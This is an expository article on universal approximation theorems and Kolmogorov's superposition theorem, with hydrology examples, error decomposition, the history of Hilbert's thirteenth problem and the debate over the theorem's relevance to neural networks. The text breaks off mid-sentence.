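# Universal approximation theorems and Kolmogorov's superposition theorem as justifications for neural networks in modelling

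## Functions, networks and three sources of error

A universal approximation theorem establishes that, for every function in some broad class, a family of neural networks contains one that comes as close to it as desired. Several groups proved such theorems around 1989, including Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989) in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*. In 1957, the Soviet mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had proved his superposition theorem, by which every continuous function of several variables can be built exactly from one-variable functions and addition. People who build models from data cite both results as reasons to use neural networks. How much support the theorems give depends on what "close" means and where a model's errors come from.

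### A model as a function

A hydrologist might have daily records of rainfall, temperature and soil moisture for a catchment (the land that drains into a river), along with the river's flow at a gauge downstream, and want a rule for calculating the flow from the other three measurements. Such a rule is a function, $y = f(x_1, x_2, x_3)$, which always gives the same output for the same inputs. The unknown relation that the rule should capture is the target function. Two days with identical input readings can have different flows, for example because rain fell between the rain gauges or the flow gauge was inaccurate, so the target is usually the average flow for those inputs.

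Hydrologists have used neural networks for this job for decades. An early example, *Rainfall-Runoff Modeling Using Artificial Neural Networks*, forecast daily runoff in the Little Patuxent River watershed in Maryland from precipitation, temperature and snowmelt. *Towards Operational Streamflow Forecasting in the Limpopo River Basin* (2026) adds solar and thermal radiation and air pressure to the inputs. For some years networks were much more accurate than the models that hydrologists built from physical processes. But Xia (2026), in *From hydrological laws to catchment models*, now describes a model with 35 parameters per catchment and no neural network that matches the accuracy of single networks on three continents. So a network is a strong candidate for $f$, but not the only one.

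### A network small enough to compute by hand

The simplest network that the theorems cover has one hidden layer, meaning one layer of units between input and output. Its formula is

$$f(x) = \sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\sigma(w_j \cdot x + b_j).$$

Here $x$ is the list of $d$ inputs and $m$ is the number of units. Unit $j$ multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results ($w_j \cdot x$), adds a constant $b_j$ called the bias, and applies a fixed one-variable function $\sigma$, the activation function. The network then multiplies each unit's result by an output weight $a_j$ and sums. A common choice of $\sigma$ today is the ReLU, $\max\{0, z\}$, which replaces negative numbers by zero. Hornik and his co-authors worked with squashing functions, which rise from 0 to 1 without ever decreasing. Deeper networks feed the results of one hidden layer into another. Depth here means the number of hidden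 layers, as in Mukherjee and Talukdar's *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks* (2026). Many authors also count the output layer and would call the formula above a two-layer network.

Now a case with two units. Let $x_1$ be the day's rain in centimetres and $x_2$ the soil moisture, from 0 for bone dry to 1 for saturated. The output is the extra flow that the rain brings, in cubic metres per second:

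$$f(x_1, x_2) = 10\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + 2x_2 - 2) + 5\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 3).$$

With 4 cm of rain on half-wet soil ($x_2 = 0.5$), one unit computes $4 + 1 - 2 = 3$ and the other $4 - 3 = 1$, so the prediction is $10 \times 3 + 5 \times 1 = 35$. With 1 cm on fairly dry soil ($x_2 = 0.25$), the two sums are $-0.5$ and $-2$. The ReLU turns both into zero, so the predicted rise in the river is zero. With 1 cm on wetter soil ($x_2 = 0.9$), the first unit gives $0.8$ and the second gives zero, so the prediction is 8.

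Without the activation function, the formula reduces to $15x_1 + 20x_2 - 35$, which gives a negative river flow of $-15$ on the dry day. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that without a nonlinear $\sigma$, the result is always a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant, however many layers the network has.

Training adjusts the weights and biases, eight numbers in this example and $m(d+2)$ in general, while $\sigma$ and $m$ stay as the modeller set them. Suppose the gauge had read 41 on the day of the 4 cm storm. Raising the output weight of 10 to 12 makes the prediction match, since $12 \times 3 + 5 = 41$, but it also moves the prediction for the wet-soil day from 8 to 9.6, which may be worse. Training software handles such trade-offs in many small steps, each shifting all the weights and biases slightly in the direction that reduces the average squared error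 over the records.

### Two ways to measure a gap

A function is continuous if small changes in its inputs produce small changes in its output. More exactly, at each point and for any tolerance $\varepsilon > 0$ there is a distance $\delta > 0$ such that moving the inputs by less than $\delta$ moves the output by less than $\varepsilon$. River flow is plausibly a continuous function of rainfall, but not below a dam whose gate springs open at a set water level, because the flow there jumps when the gate opens.

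The theorems also compare functions over a particular region, which must usually be compact, meaning that it is bounded and closed (it includes its own edge). Rainfall from 0 to 30 cm, temperature from −20 to 40 °C and soil moisture from 0 to 1, end points included, make a compact box. The function $1/x$ is continuous for $0 < x \le 1$, but that interval lacks its end point 0, where $1/x$ grows without limit and so does its difference from any ReLU network. The error is also unlimited for $x^2$ on the whole line, because a ReLU network with finitely many units is a straight line beyond its last bend. A continuous function on a compact set cannot grow without limit, because it has a largest value, and a single $\delta$ works for the whole region. A storm of 35 cm lies outside the box, so a guarantee for the box does not cover it.

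On a compact set $K$, the uniform error between a model $f$ and a target $g$ is the largest gap anywhere:

$$\|f - g\|_\infty = \max_{x \in K} |f(x) - g(x)|.$$

The mean-square error is the average of $(f(x) - g(x))^2$, with each input weighted by how often it occurs. A small uniform error implies a small mean-square error, since a gap of at most $\varepsilon$ everywhere has an average square of at most $\varepsilon^2$. But the mean-square error can be small even when the gap is arbitrarily large on inputs that rarely occur.

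A model can have a small mean-square error and a large uniform error. For example, if rainfall is rescaled to run from 0 to 1 with all values equally likely, a model might match the target everywhere except on an interval of width 0.0003, where its overestimate rises linearly to 100 cubic metres per second and then falls linearly to zero. A spike of height $h$ and width $w$ contributes $h^2 w/3$ to the mean-square error, which here is $100^2 \times 0.0003 / 3 = 1$. The root-mean-square error is therefore 1 cubic metre per second, which looks excellent, but the uniform error is 100. Making the spike a hundred times narrower reduces the mean-square error to 0.01 and leaves the uniform error unchanged. A network can produce such a spike with only three ReLU units.

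In hydrology, the narrow interval might well be a rare storm that causes flooding. The field's usual score, the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency, is one minus the ratio of the mean-square error to the variance of the flow, so it also averages over errors. A perfect score is 1, and Xia reports medians on British catchments of 0.863 for the process-based model and 0.869 for one of the networks. Squaring penalises large errors heavily, but a rare enough error still barely affects the score.

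### Exact representation and approximation

A network can match some functions exactly, which is called representation. For example, it can represent the absolute value as $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$.

By contrast, no finite ReLU network equals the function $x^2$ on the interval from 0 to 1, because the graph of a one-input ReLU network is made of straight pieces and the parabola has none. But $m$ units can join $m+1$ evenly spaced points on the curve with straight lines, and the largest error is then $1/(4m^2)$, or 0.0025 with ten units and 0.000025 with a hundred. Such networks can approximate $x^2$ to within any positive error, though the error never reaches zero. Mathematicians call a family of functions dense in a larger class if it has a member within any chosen distance of every function in that class, just as fractions come as close as one likes to $\sqrt{2}$ without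 equalling it.

Whether a family is dense can depend on how distance is measured. *Universal Approximation* (Sutherland, 2025) approximates a function that jumps from 0 to 1 with a sequence of increasingly steep continuous ramps. The average error tends to zero, but the uniform error never falls below a half, because a continuous function cannot jump and so must be off by at least that much at or near the jump.

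Exact agreement at finitely many points is easy to achieve, but it is worth less than exact agreement on the whole box. Hornik and colleagues prove that a network with $n$ hidden units can reproduce any $n$ outputs at $n$ distinct input points. A year of daily records therefore needs at most 365 units for a perfect fit, but that fit guarantees nothing about the network's output for any other day. Kolmogorov's theorem gives equality on the whole box, while the 1989 theorems give approximation there.

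### Where the error of a trained model comes from

A modeller never sees the target function, only a finite sample of noisy records, and has to make do with whatever function the training software returns. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, split the resulting error into parts. Write $E(f)$ for the average loss of a function $f$ over all the days it might face, where the loss is, say, the squared miss. Four functions come into it: $f^*$, the best possible predictor of any kind; $f^*_F$, the best one in the chosen family $F$, such as all networks of a certain size; $f_n$, the member of $F$ that best fits the $n$ records; and $\tilde f_n$, the one that training actually delivers. Then

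$$E(\tilde f_n) - E(f^*) = \underbrace{E(f^*_F) - E(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}} + \underbrace{E(f_n) - E(f^*_F)}_{\text{estimation}} + \underbrace{E(\tilde f_n) - E(f_n)}_{\text{optimisation}}.$$

The identity is trivial because the intermediate terms cancel. Bottou and Bousquet average each part over the random draw of the sample. Approximation error comes from the limits of the family of functions, estimation error from choosing a function using a finite sample, and optimisation error from training that stops short of the best fit. The split excludes $E(f^*)$, the noise that no function of these inputs can remove.

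An invented example shows how approximation error can fall while estimation error rises. Let the true flow be $10 + 20x$, where $x$ is rainfall rescaled to run from 0 to 1, with all values equally likely. The hydrologist has 100 flow readings, one at the centre of each hundredth of the range, and each is 6 too high or 6 too low with equal chance. The model is a network of $k$ threshold units that switch from 0 to 1 at evenly spaced rainfall values, so its graph is a staircase with $k$ steps. Training sets only the heights, and the best fit puts each step at the average of the readings on it. The approximation error is then $(20/k)^2/12$, the mean-square gap between the true line and the best staircase. The estimation error is $36k/100$, because each height is the average of $100/k$ readings.

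| Units | Approximation error | Estimation error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.33 | 0.36 | 33.69 |
| 5 | 1.33 | 1.80 | 3.13 |
| 20 | 0.08 | 7.20 | 7.28 |
| 100 | 0.003 | 36.00 | 36.00 |

The hundred-unit network is the worst model in the table, although its approximation error is very small and it fits all hundred readings exactly. Noise alone gives any model an error of 36 on new days, and the hundred-unit network doubles this because each of its steps copies the error in a single reading. The five-unit network has an approximation error 400 times larger, but it adds less than a tenth as much error to the 36.

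Optimisation error can make the five-unit network just as inaccurate. Suppose training stalls with all five steps at the same height, equal to the overall average flow. The total error goes from 3.13 back up to 33.69, and the difference of 30.56 is optimisation error, because the family still contains the good staircase and minimising the error on the sample would still select it.

The table shows the classical trade-off, in which a larger family lowers approximation error and raises estimation error, though this need not hold for every network. *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) notes that, by this reasoning, some architectures used in practice are so large that learning should fail, but that the reasoning does not prove it must. The division of error into three parts is valid even where the trade-off does not hold. Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) organise their review, *Error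 Analysis of Deep Learning*, around this division, calling estimation error "statistical error". They remark that many analyses assume perfect training, which sets the optimisation error to zero.

Hornik and colleagues drew a bolder conclusion from their theorem in 1989. They claimed that if a network fails in an application, the cause must be too few hidden units (approximation error), the lack of a deterministic relation between input and target (noise), or inadequate learning. "Inadequate learning" then has to cover everything else, including both the hundred-unit staircase and the stalled one.

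Kolmogorov's theorem and the universal approximation theorems concern only approximation error. The question is what, if anything, they imply about estimation and optimisation error.

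## Exact representation: Kolmogorov's superposition theorem

A family of models that contains every continuous function has no approximation error for a continuous target. Kolmogorov's superposition theorem describes such a family, built from functions of one variable. The theorem arose from a question about algebraic equations.

### Hilbert's thirteenth problem

In 1900 the German mathematician David Hilbert posed 23 problems at a congress in Paris. The thirteenth is about equations of the seventh degree. A classical change of variable removes several terms from any equation of degree five or more. As Morris (2020), in *Hilbert 13*, explains, this leaves one free coefficient in the fifth degree, two in the sixth and three in the seventh, where the equation becomes

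$$x^7 + ax^3 + bx^2 + cx + 1 = 0.$$

So the solution $x$ depends on three numbers. Hilbert asked whether one could build it from functions of only two variables, by feeding the results of some into others. For example, $ab + c$ has three variables, but one can build it from multiplication and addition, which each take two numbers. Hilbert expected this to be impossible for the solution of the seventh-degree equation, even if one could use any continuous functions of two variables.

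Anatoliy Vitushkin, a student of Kolmogorov's, later wrote that nobody before Kolmogorov had dared to doubt Hilbert's conjecture. In 1954 Vitushkin himself had proved a result in Hilbert's favour for smooth functions. In 1956 Kolmogorov showed that continuous functions of three variables are enough to build continuous functions of any number of variables. Vladimir Arnold, a 19-year-old third-year undergraduate according to the preface to Arnold's *Collected Works* (2009), then showed that functions of two variables are enough, which refuted Hilbert's conjecture for continuous functions. The journal *Doklady* received Arnold's paper, *On functions of three variables* (1957), on 6 April 1957. On 20 June it received Kolmogorov's *On the representation of continuous functions of many variables* (1957), which showed that functions of one variable are enough, with addition as the only operation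 that combines two numbers.

Hilbert allowed functions that are merely continuous, and *Kolmogorov–Arnold stability* (2025) points out that this made Kolmogorov and Arnold's results possible. A stricter version of the problem, which allows only algebraic functions, was still open when Vitushkin surveyed the field in *On Hilbert's thirteenth problem and related questions* (2004).

### The formula

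Let $f$ be a continuous target with $n \ge 2$ inputs, each between 0 and 1. By Kolmogorov's theorem,

$$f(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \Phi_0(s_0) + \Phi_1(s_1) + \dots + \Phi_{2n}(s_{2n}), \qquad s_q = \varphi_{q,1}(x_1) + \dots + \varphi_{q,n}(x_n),$$

where every $\Phi_q$ and $\varphi_{q,p}$ is a continuous function of one variable. There are $n(2n+1)$ inner functions $\varphi_{q,p}$, and the same ones serve for every target. Only the $2n+1$ outer functions $\Phi_q$ depend on $f$. With two inputs that makes ten inner functions and five outer ones:

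$$f(x,y) = \Phi_0\big(\varphi_{0,1}(x) + \varphi_{0,2}(y)\big) + \dots + \Phi_4\big(\varphi_{4,1}(x) + \varphi_{4,2}(y)\big).$$

The hydrologist with three inputs would need 21 inner functions and seven outer ones.

Some targets need far less. The product of two numbers is

$$xy = \frac{(x+y)^2}{4} - \frac{(x-y)^2}{4},$$

so two terms are enough, with $x+y$ and $x-y$ as the inner sums and $t^2/4$ and $-t^2/4$ as the outer functions. For $x = 0.3$ and $y = 0.5$ this gives $0.16 - 0.01 = 0.15$. Morris gets the same product from logarithms and an exponential, so a target can have several such formulas.

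The inner sums $x+y$ and $x-y$ suit the product but fail for other targets, even $x^2$. We can see this by adding a function's values at the four points $(0.5, 0)$, $(1, 0.5)$, $(0.5, 1)$ and $(0, 0.5)$, with alternating signs starting with plus. Any function of $x+y$ gives zero, because the first and last points have the same sum, 0.5, and the middle two have the same sum, 1.5. Any function of $x-y$ also gives zero, because the first two points have the same difference and so do the last two. But $x^2$ gives $0.25 - 1 + 0.25 - 0 = -0.5$, so no choice of outer functions can produce it from $x+y$ and $x-y$. Ismailov (2015), in *On the representation by linear superpositions*, calls a set of points like these four a closed path. Kolmogorov had to find, before knowing the target, inner sums that have no closed path anywhere in the square.

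### Packing two numbers into one

The idea behind the proof is easier to see if the functions may jump. In that case a single term is enough, as Schmidt-Hieber (2020), in *The Kolmogorov-Arnold representation theorem revisited*, shows by interleaving digits. Take $x = 0.27$ and $y = 0.85$. The inner function spaces out the digits of its input with zeros, which turns 0.27 into 2.07 and 0.85 into 8.05. The inner sum is

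$$\frac{2.07}{10} + \frac{8.05}{100} = 0.207 + 0.0805 = 0.2875,$$

and its digits come alternately from $x$ and $y$. Anyone who has 0.2875 can read off both inputs again. The outer function consists of that unpacking followed by the target. Its value at 0.2875 is 0.2295 if the target is $xy$, and 1.12 if the target is $x + y$.

Since the inner part is the same for every target, the outer function contains all the information about the target. If there are two inputs with two decimals each, the target is a square table of 10,000 values, and the outer function is the same values in a single row, indexed from 0.0000 to 0.9999. A modeller would still have to learn all 10,000 values from data.

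This version also has discontinuous inner and outer functions. With $y$ fixed at 0.5, the inner sum approaches 0.15909… as $x$ rises through 0.19, 0.199, and so on, then jumps to 0.25 when $x$ reaches 0.2. The outer function jumps at 0.25, because 0.249999 unpacks to $(0.299, 0.499)$ but 0.25 unpacks to $(0.2, 0.5)$. For the target $xy$, it drops there from about 0.15 to 0.10, although $xy$ is continuous. Schmidt-Hieber finds such jumps in the binary version at every number with a terminating binary expansion.

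Any single continuous inner sum must give at least two different points of the square the same value, because Netto proved that no continuous one-to-one correspondence exists between a square and an interval.

Schmidt-Hieber repairs the outer function by writing the inputs in binary, doubling each digit so that only 0 and 2 occur, interleaving the digits, and reading the result in base three. The resulting codes form the Cantor set, which has gaps. For instance, the two binary forms of one half, 0.0111… and 0.1000…, become 1/3 and 2/3. Codes that are close together share their leading digits and so represent nearby inputs, which makes the outer function continuous on the Cantor set whenever the target is continuous. The inner function still has jumps, and the outer function can be much rougher than the target. With two inputs and a target of limited steepness, codes a distance $h$ apart can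 have outputs that differ by a multiple of $h^{0.32}$, which for small $h$ is far more than $h$.

### How the proof keeps everything continuous

Kolmogorov used several codes at once, each of which can fail at some points. *An Algorithm for Computing Lipschitz Inner Functions in Kolmogorov's Superposition Theorem* (Actor and Knepley, 2017) outlines the original proof. Braun and Griebel's *On a constructive proof of Kolmogorov's superposition theorem* gives a variant with an explicit inner function $\psi$ that Mario Köppen had proposed. For two inputs and decimal digits, their formulas give the numbers below.

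The function $\psi$ is continuous and strictly increasing, but nearly all of the increase happens in narrow intervals. It rises by only 0.008 from 0.5 to 0.5889, then by 0.092 from 0.5889 to 0.6. Every tenth of the interval of inputs has this pattern and contains smaller copies of it. Like Schmidt-Hieber's function, $\psi$ spaces out the digits of its input; for example, $\psi(0.27) = 0.207$.

The slow stretches of $x$ and $y$ cut the square into 100 blocks separated by narrow streets, a system Arnold called a town. The inner sum is $\psi(x) + 0.101\,\psi(y)$, with the multiplier rounded. On the block with $x$ from 0.2 to 0.2889 and $y$ from 0.8 to 0.8889, this sum stays between 0.2808 and 0.2896. Its lowest value on the block just above is 0.2909, and its highest value on the block just below is 0.2795. The sum's values on different blocks lie in separate intervals, and the same is true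 of the smaller blocks at every finer level.

Actor and Knepley try a simpler inner sum, $x + \sqrt{2}\,y$, which has a different value for every pair of rational numbers but does not separate the blocks. For example, the points $(0.5, 0)$ and $(0, 0.3536)$ lie in different blocks and both have the value 0.5 (the second coordinate is $1/(2\sqrt 2)$, rounded). The flat stretches of the inner functions keep the values on different blocks separate.

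No two blocks share an address, so one can set the outer function separately on each address, for example to some fraction of the target's value in that block, and then join the values continuously. The outer function is unreliable for points in the streets, because their inner sums can fall anywhere, including on the address of a distant block.

Kolmogorov's remedy was to use $2n+1$ copies of the grid, each shifted a little. In Braun and Griebel's version the shift from one copy to the next is $1/90 = 0.0111\ldots$, exactly the width of a gap, so that gaps in different copies never overlap. The same shift also works for the finer grids, because the later digits of 0.0111… match the widths of the smaller gaps. For two inputs there are five copies:

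| Copy | First gap (repeats every 0.1) | $x = 0.27$ | $y = 0.85$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0889 to 0.1000 | clear | clear |
| 1 | 0.0778 to 0.0889 | clear | clear |
| 2 | 0.0667 to 0.0778 | in a gap | clear |
| 3 | 0.0556 to 0.0667 | clear | clear |
| 4 | 0.0444 to 0.0556 | clear | in a gap |

The point $(0.27, 0.85)$ lies in a street in copies 2 and 4, and inside a block in copies 0, 1 and 3. In general, each of the $n$ coordinates can put a point in a street in at most one copy. Using $2n+1$ copies therefore ensures that every point lies inside a block in at least $n+1$ of them, which is a majority.

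The first guess uses a grid so fine that the target hardly varies within a block. On each address, the outer function equals the target's value at some point in the corresponding block, divided by $n+1$. Between addresses, it stays between $-M/(n+1)$ and $M/(n+1)$, where $M$ is the largest absolute value of the target.

Suppose that $M = 90$ and that the target is about 60 near our point. Copies 0, 1 and 3 then contribute 20 each, which already adds up to the right answer. Copies 2 and 4 each add some unwanted amount between −30 and 30. The guess could therefore be anything from 0 to 120, which is a poor estimate, but its error is at most 60, or two thirds of $M$. With $n$ inputs the unwanted terms contribute at most $\frac{n}{n+1}M$. Actor and Knepley also allow the target to vary by $M/(2n+2)$ within a block, so for the first guess $f_1$ they get

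$$\|f - f_1\|_\infty \le \left(\frac{n}{n+1} + \frac{1}{2n+2}\right)M = \frac{2n+1}{2n+2}\,M.$$

For two inputs the factor is 5/6. A finer grid brings it as close to 2/3 as one likes.

The remaining error, $f - f_1$, is continuous, so a second round can approximate it in the same way. This round uses a finer grid but the same inner functions, since these separate the blocks at every level. It leaves an error of at most $(5/6)^2 M$, and each later round reduces this bound by another factor of 5/6. After 26 rounds the error is below 1 per cent of $M$. The corrections to each outer function shrink by the same factor, so their sum converges to a continuous function. With these limits as the outer functions, the error is zero.

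The factor's exact size does not matter as long as it is below 1. Braun and Griebel divide the target by $2n+1$ instead of $n+1$, and their factor is just above $2n/(2n+1)$, or 0.8 for two inputs. They also stress that equality takes infinitely many rounds. Stopping earlier gives an approximation. Every round needs the target's values on a grid over the whole cube, so the work grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

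### Fewer and better inner functions

For two inputs, the fifteen functions come down to two. George Lorentz observed that one outer function is enough. The reason is simple: adding suitable constants to the inner sums moves their ranges to separate stretches of the number line, and a single function can then equal $\Phi_0$ on one stretch, $\Phi_1$ on the next and so on. David Sprecher replaced the inner functions by shifted and rescaled copies of one function. Together these changes give

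$$f(x_1, \dots, x_n) = \sum_{q=0}^{2n} \Phi\!\left(\sum_{p=1}^{n} \lambda_p\,\psi(x_p + qa) + c_q\right),$$

in which only $\Phi$ depends on the target. The number of terms cannot come down as well. Yaki Sternfeld proved that $2n+1$ is the smallest number that works for all continuous targets.

Jean-Pierre Kahane found that suitable inner functions are not rare. *A superposition theorem of Kolmogorov type for bounded continuous functions* (2021) describes Kahane's version as one of the sharpest, with a particularly simple proof. Morris works through a close variant by Torbjörn Hedberg for two inputs. It starts with any five continuous functions and a single target. An arbitrarily small change gives the five functions flat steps with rational heights. The inner sums are $\varphi_q(x) + \lambda\varphi_q(y)$ with $\lambda$ irrational, so each sum takes different values on different blocks of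 a grid, and a first approximation leaves an error less than 7/8 the size of the target. A theorem of René Baire then guarantees that some five functions achieve this bound for every target on an infinite list. Every continuous function is close to a multiple of a target on the list, so the same five functions work for it too, with the factor raised from 7/8 to 8/9 to cover the small mismatch.

In Baire's sense, then, almost every choice of five continuous functions works. But Vitushkin and Gennadi Henkin showed that no choice of continuously differentiable functions does, so the exceptions include nearly every function a modeller would write down. *Explicit Construction of Approximate Kolmogorov Superpositions with C2 Smoothness* (2025) uses inner and outer functions with two continuous derivatives, but the resulting representation is approximate rather than exact.

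The inner functions can be much less steep than Köppen's, which climbs by 0.046 between 0.5889 and 0.59, an average slope of about 42. Just before 0.599 its average slope over a short stretch is about 205, and finer levels are steeper still. B. L. Fridman proved in 1967 that the inner functions can be Lipschitz with constant 1, meaning that their values at two points never differ by more than the distance between the points. Fridman's result included no method for computing such a function, and Actor and Knepley published the first algorithm fifty years later. At each level, the algorithm splits every long interval by opening a gap around its midpoint. If the midpoint already lies in a gap of another copy, the algorithm first fills in a small flat piece there, so that no point ever falls into the gaps of two copies. The slopes at level $j$ stay at or below $1 - 2^{-j}$.

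Explicit versions of the theorem have a history of mistakes. In the 1990s Sprecher published an algorithm for the inner and outer functions, with a convergence proof that assumed $\psi$ was continuous and increasing. Braun and Griebel show that Sprecher's $\psi$ is neither continuous nor increasing, since it falls from 0.55175 at 0.58999 to 0.55 at 0.59. Köppen proposed a corrected function in 2002 but did not prove that it had the required properties. Braun and Griebel supplied that proof, and they describe the result as the first correct constructive proof known to them. Nakamura, Mines and Kreinovich (1993), in *Guaranteed Intervals for Kolmogorov's Theorem (and Their Possible Relation to Neural Networks)*, had already proved a version within constructive mathematics, where a proof that something exists must include a method for constructing it.

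### Which functions the theorem covers

Many papers on neural networks state the theorem too broadly. In *Addressing common misinterpretations of KART and UAT in neural network literature*, Ismailov (2024) collects examples, some from papers on Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, a recent design modelled on the theorem's formula.

A popular paraphrase of Kolmogorov's theorem is that addition is the only true function of several variables, because every other function reduces to addition and functions of one variable. This is true, but Kolmogorov proved it only for continuous functions, which leaves out division, for example, because it is discontinuous where the divisor is zero. Ismailov's work on closed paths extends the result to all functions. If Kolmogorov's inner sums had a closed path in the cube, every function that the formula can represent would satisfy one fixed equation between its values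 at finitely many points, as in the example with $x+y$ and $x-y$. But a continuous function can take any values at finitely many points, so some continuous function would violate the equation, contradicting Kolmogorov's theorem. Hence there are no closed paths, and Ismailov proves that in their absence every function, however discontinuous, has a representation with the same inner functions.

A discontinuity in the target appears in the outer function. In the version with a single $\Phi$, $\Phi$ must be discontinuous if the target is bounded and discontinuous, and unbounded if the target is unbounded. The flow below the dam with the sudden gate therefore has an exact formula of Kolmogorov's type, but its outer function is discontinuous.

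The other frequent mistake is about where the theorem holds. Ismailov quotes papers that claim continuous inner and outer functions exist for any continuous function on a bounded domain, a term that normally means an open region, without its edge. Kolmogorov's theorem covers the closed cube, and it extends to any compact set because a continuous function on a compact set always extends continuously to a cube around it. A continuous function on an open region may have no such extension. An example is again $1/x$, now on the open square where $x$ and $y$ lie strictly between 0 and 1. The inner functions are continuous on the closed interval from 0 to 1, so the inner sums stay bounded, and so do the values of continuous outer functions. A sum of five bounded terms cannot equal $1/x$, which is unbounded. Ismailov's theorem still provides an exact formula for it, but with a discontinuous outer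 function.

The restriction to a cube also matters for Hilbert's own problem, because the coefficients $a$, $b$ and $c$ can be any real numbers. *On Hilbert's 13th Problem* (Feng and Gartside, 2009) proves the theorem for all continuous functions of $n$ real variables, still with $2n+1$ terms and continuous functions throughout. The result also covers $1/x$ on the open square, because the substitution $t = \ln\frac{x}{1-x}$ maps the open interval from 0 to 1 onto the whole number line. The inner functions then need to be continuous only on the open interval and may grow without limit towards its ends.

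## Kolmogorov's formula read as a network: the dispute over its relevance

For three inputs, Kolmogorov's formula combines the results of 21 inner functions into seven sums, applies an outer function to each sum, and adds the seven results to give the output. This structure looks much like a neural network, and in 1987 Robert Hecht-Nielsen said that it was one in his paper *Kolmogorov's Mapping Neural Network Existence Theorem*, presented at a neural-network conference in San Diego. Critics soon replied that the resemblance is of no use for learning from data.

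### Hecht-Nielsen's network

Ismailov (2020), in *A Three Layer Neural Network Can Represent Any Multivariate Function*, sets out the network layer by layer, with a slightly later version of Sprecher's inner function than Hecht-Nielsen used. The input layer only passes on the $n$ inputs. The middle layer has $2n+1$ units, and unit $k$ (from 0 to $2n$) computes

$$z_k = \sum_{p=1}^{n} \lambda^{p-1}\,\psi(x_p + \varepsilon k),$$

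where $\psi$, $\lambda$ and $\varepsilon$ are the same for every target. The output unit applies a function $\Phi_k$ to each $z_k$ and adds the results. Hecht-Nielsen's theorem is that for every continuous target on the cube, some choice of the $\Phi_k$ makes this network equal to the target.

Unusually, these middle units apply $\psi$ before forming the weighted sum. Nakamura and colleagues get ordinary units by using two hidden layers. The first has $n(2n+1)$ units, each of which shifts one input and applies $\psi$. The second has $2n+1$ units, which form the weighted sums and apply the outer function. The hydrologist's network would have 21 units in the first layer and seven in the second. To model the flow at a second gauge as well, the hydrologist could use the same 21 units, because the inner functions do not depend on the target. Hecht-Nielsen also pointed out this advantage.

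Hecht-Nielsen conceded that the theorem guarantees only that the network exists and does not show how to construct it. He also expected later research to reveal more about such networks. Many modellers took from the theorem a rule of thumb of $2n+1$ hidden units, although that number counts units whose activation function changes with the target function.

Funahashi (1989), in *On the Approximate Realization of Continuous Mappings by Neural Networks*, credits this observation to Y. Uesaka in 1971 and Tomaso Poggio in 1983. Funahashi also saw the problem with it, which is that the units do not apply a given sigmoid, an activation function that tends to 0 on the far left and to 1 on the far right. The networks people trained in the 1980s had the same sigmoid in every hidden unit.

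### Rough inner functions

By 1989 Poggio was arguing against the theorem's relevance. Poggio and Girosi (1989), in *A Theory of Networks for Approximation and Learning*, call it "almost irrelevant in the context of networks for learning". Their journal note, *Representation Properties of Networks* (1989), has the blunter subtitle *Kolmogorov's Theorem Is Irrelevant*. They give two reasons, one about the inner functions and one about the outer functions.

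Poggio and Girosi argue that a network that learns from a sample must have smooth units if it is to give sensible outputs for new inputs and tolerate small disturbances. But Vitushkin and Henkin had proved that the inner functions in Kolmogorov's formula cannot all be continuously differentiable. Poggio and Girosi compare these functions to hashing functions, which programmers use to scatter data over a table of addresses.

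The version of the theorem that Hecht-Nielsen used has very rough inner functions. Sprecher proved in 1965 that, with $n$ inputs, a change of $\delta$ in the argument of the inner function $\psi$ changes its value by at most a constant times $\delta^{\alpha}$, where $\alpha = \ln 2/\ln(2n+2)$. For two inputs, $\alpha$ is 0.39, so a change of 0.001 can move $\psi$ by up to 0.07 times the constant. For ten inputs, $\alpha$ is 0.22, and the same change can move $\psi$ by up to 0.21 times the constant.

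This roughness is avoidable, however. Fridman's inner functions are Lipschitz with constant 1, so they change by at most 0.001 for the same change in the input. They still cannot all be continuously differentiable. The ReLU is not continuously differentiable either, and it works well in practice, but it has only one corner, at zero. At least one inner function must have infinitely many corners or worse, so no finite ReLU network can reproduce it exactly. If every inner function had only finitely many corners, some small cube would avoid them all, and on that cube the formula would hold with continuously differentiable inner functions, which Vitushkin and Henkin's theorem rules out.

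The claim that rough inner functions prevent learning is also doubtful. These functions are the same for every target function, so training does not have to find them. They also do not amplify noise in the inputs as long as the formula is exact, because the output is then the target's value at the disturbed input, and a smooth target changes little.

The trouble comes from errors inside the network. Take ten inputs and divide the range of each into ten, which makes $10^{10}$ blocks. If each inner function rises by at most 1, the addresses of all the blocks must fit within the inner sum's range of at most 10, so they are on average no more than $10^{-9}$ apart. The single-precision numbers common in neural-network software have about seven significant digits, so rounding alone can move a sum to another block's address. Poggio and Girosi conclude more generally in an appendix that the formula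 gives very poor accuracy in finite-precision arithmetic. A Lipschitz inner function does not help, because the crowding comes from the number of blocks.

### A new outer function for every target

Poggio and Girosi's other argument is harder to answer. They describe learning as adjusting a list of numbers in a formula whose form is fixed. In Kolmogorov's network, the form of the outer function changes with the target, and the function takes at least as many bits to describe as the target does. A modeller who does not know the target does not know this activation function either, and learning it would amount to learning the target.

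Merriman (1990), a UCLA mathematician, estimated how rapidly the formula's outer function must vary in a Usenet thread called *Searching for 13th Hilbert Problem article*. Recording a general smooth function of $n$ variables on a grid with spacing $h$ takes about $(1/h)^n$ values. The formula encodes all of them in a function of one variable, which therefore has to vary on a scale of $h^n$. With $h = 0.1$, that means 1,000 values for three inputs and ten billion for ten. An ordinary network would need exponentially many units to approximate such an outer function, and the formula's count of $2n+1$ units leaves these out.

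Vitushkin's theorem of 1954 gives a more exact account of this exchange between variables and smoothness. Let a function of $n$ variables have $r$ continuous derivatives, and let the last of these change by at most a constant times $\delta^{\alpha}$ over a distance $\delta$. Vitushkin's measure is

$$\chi = \frac{r + \alpha}{n},$$

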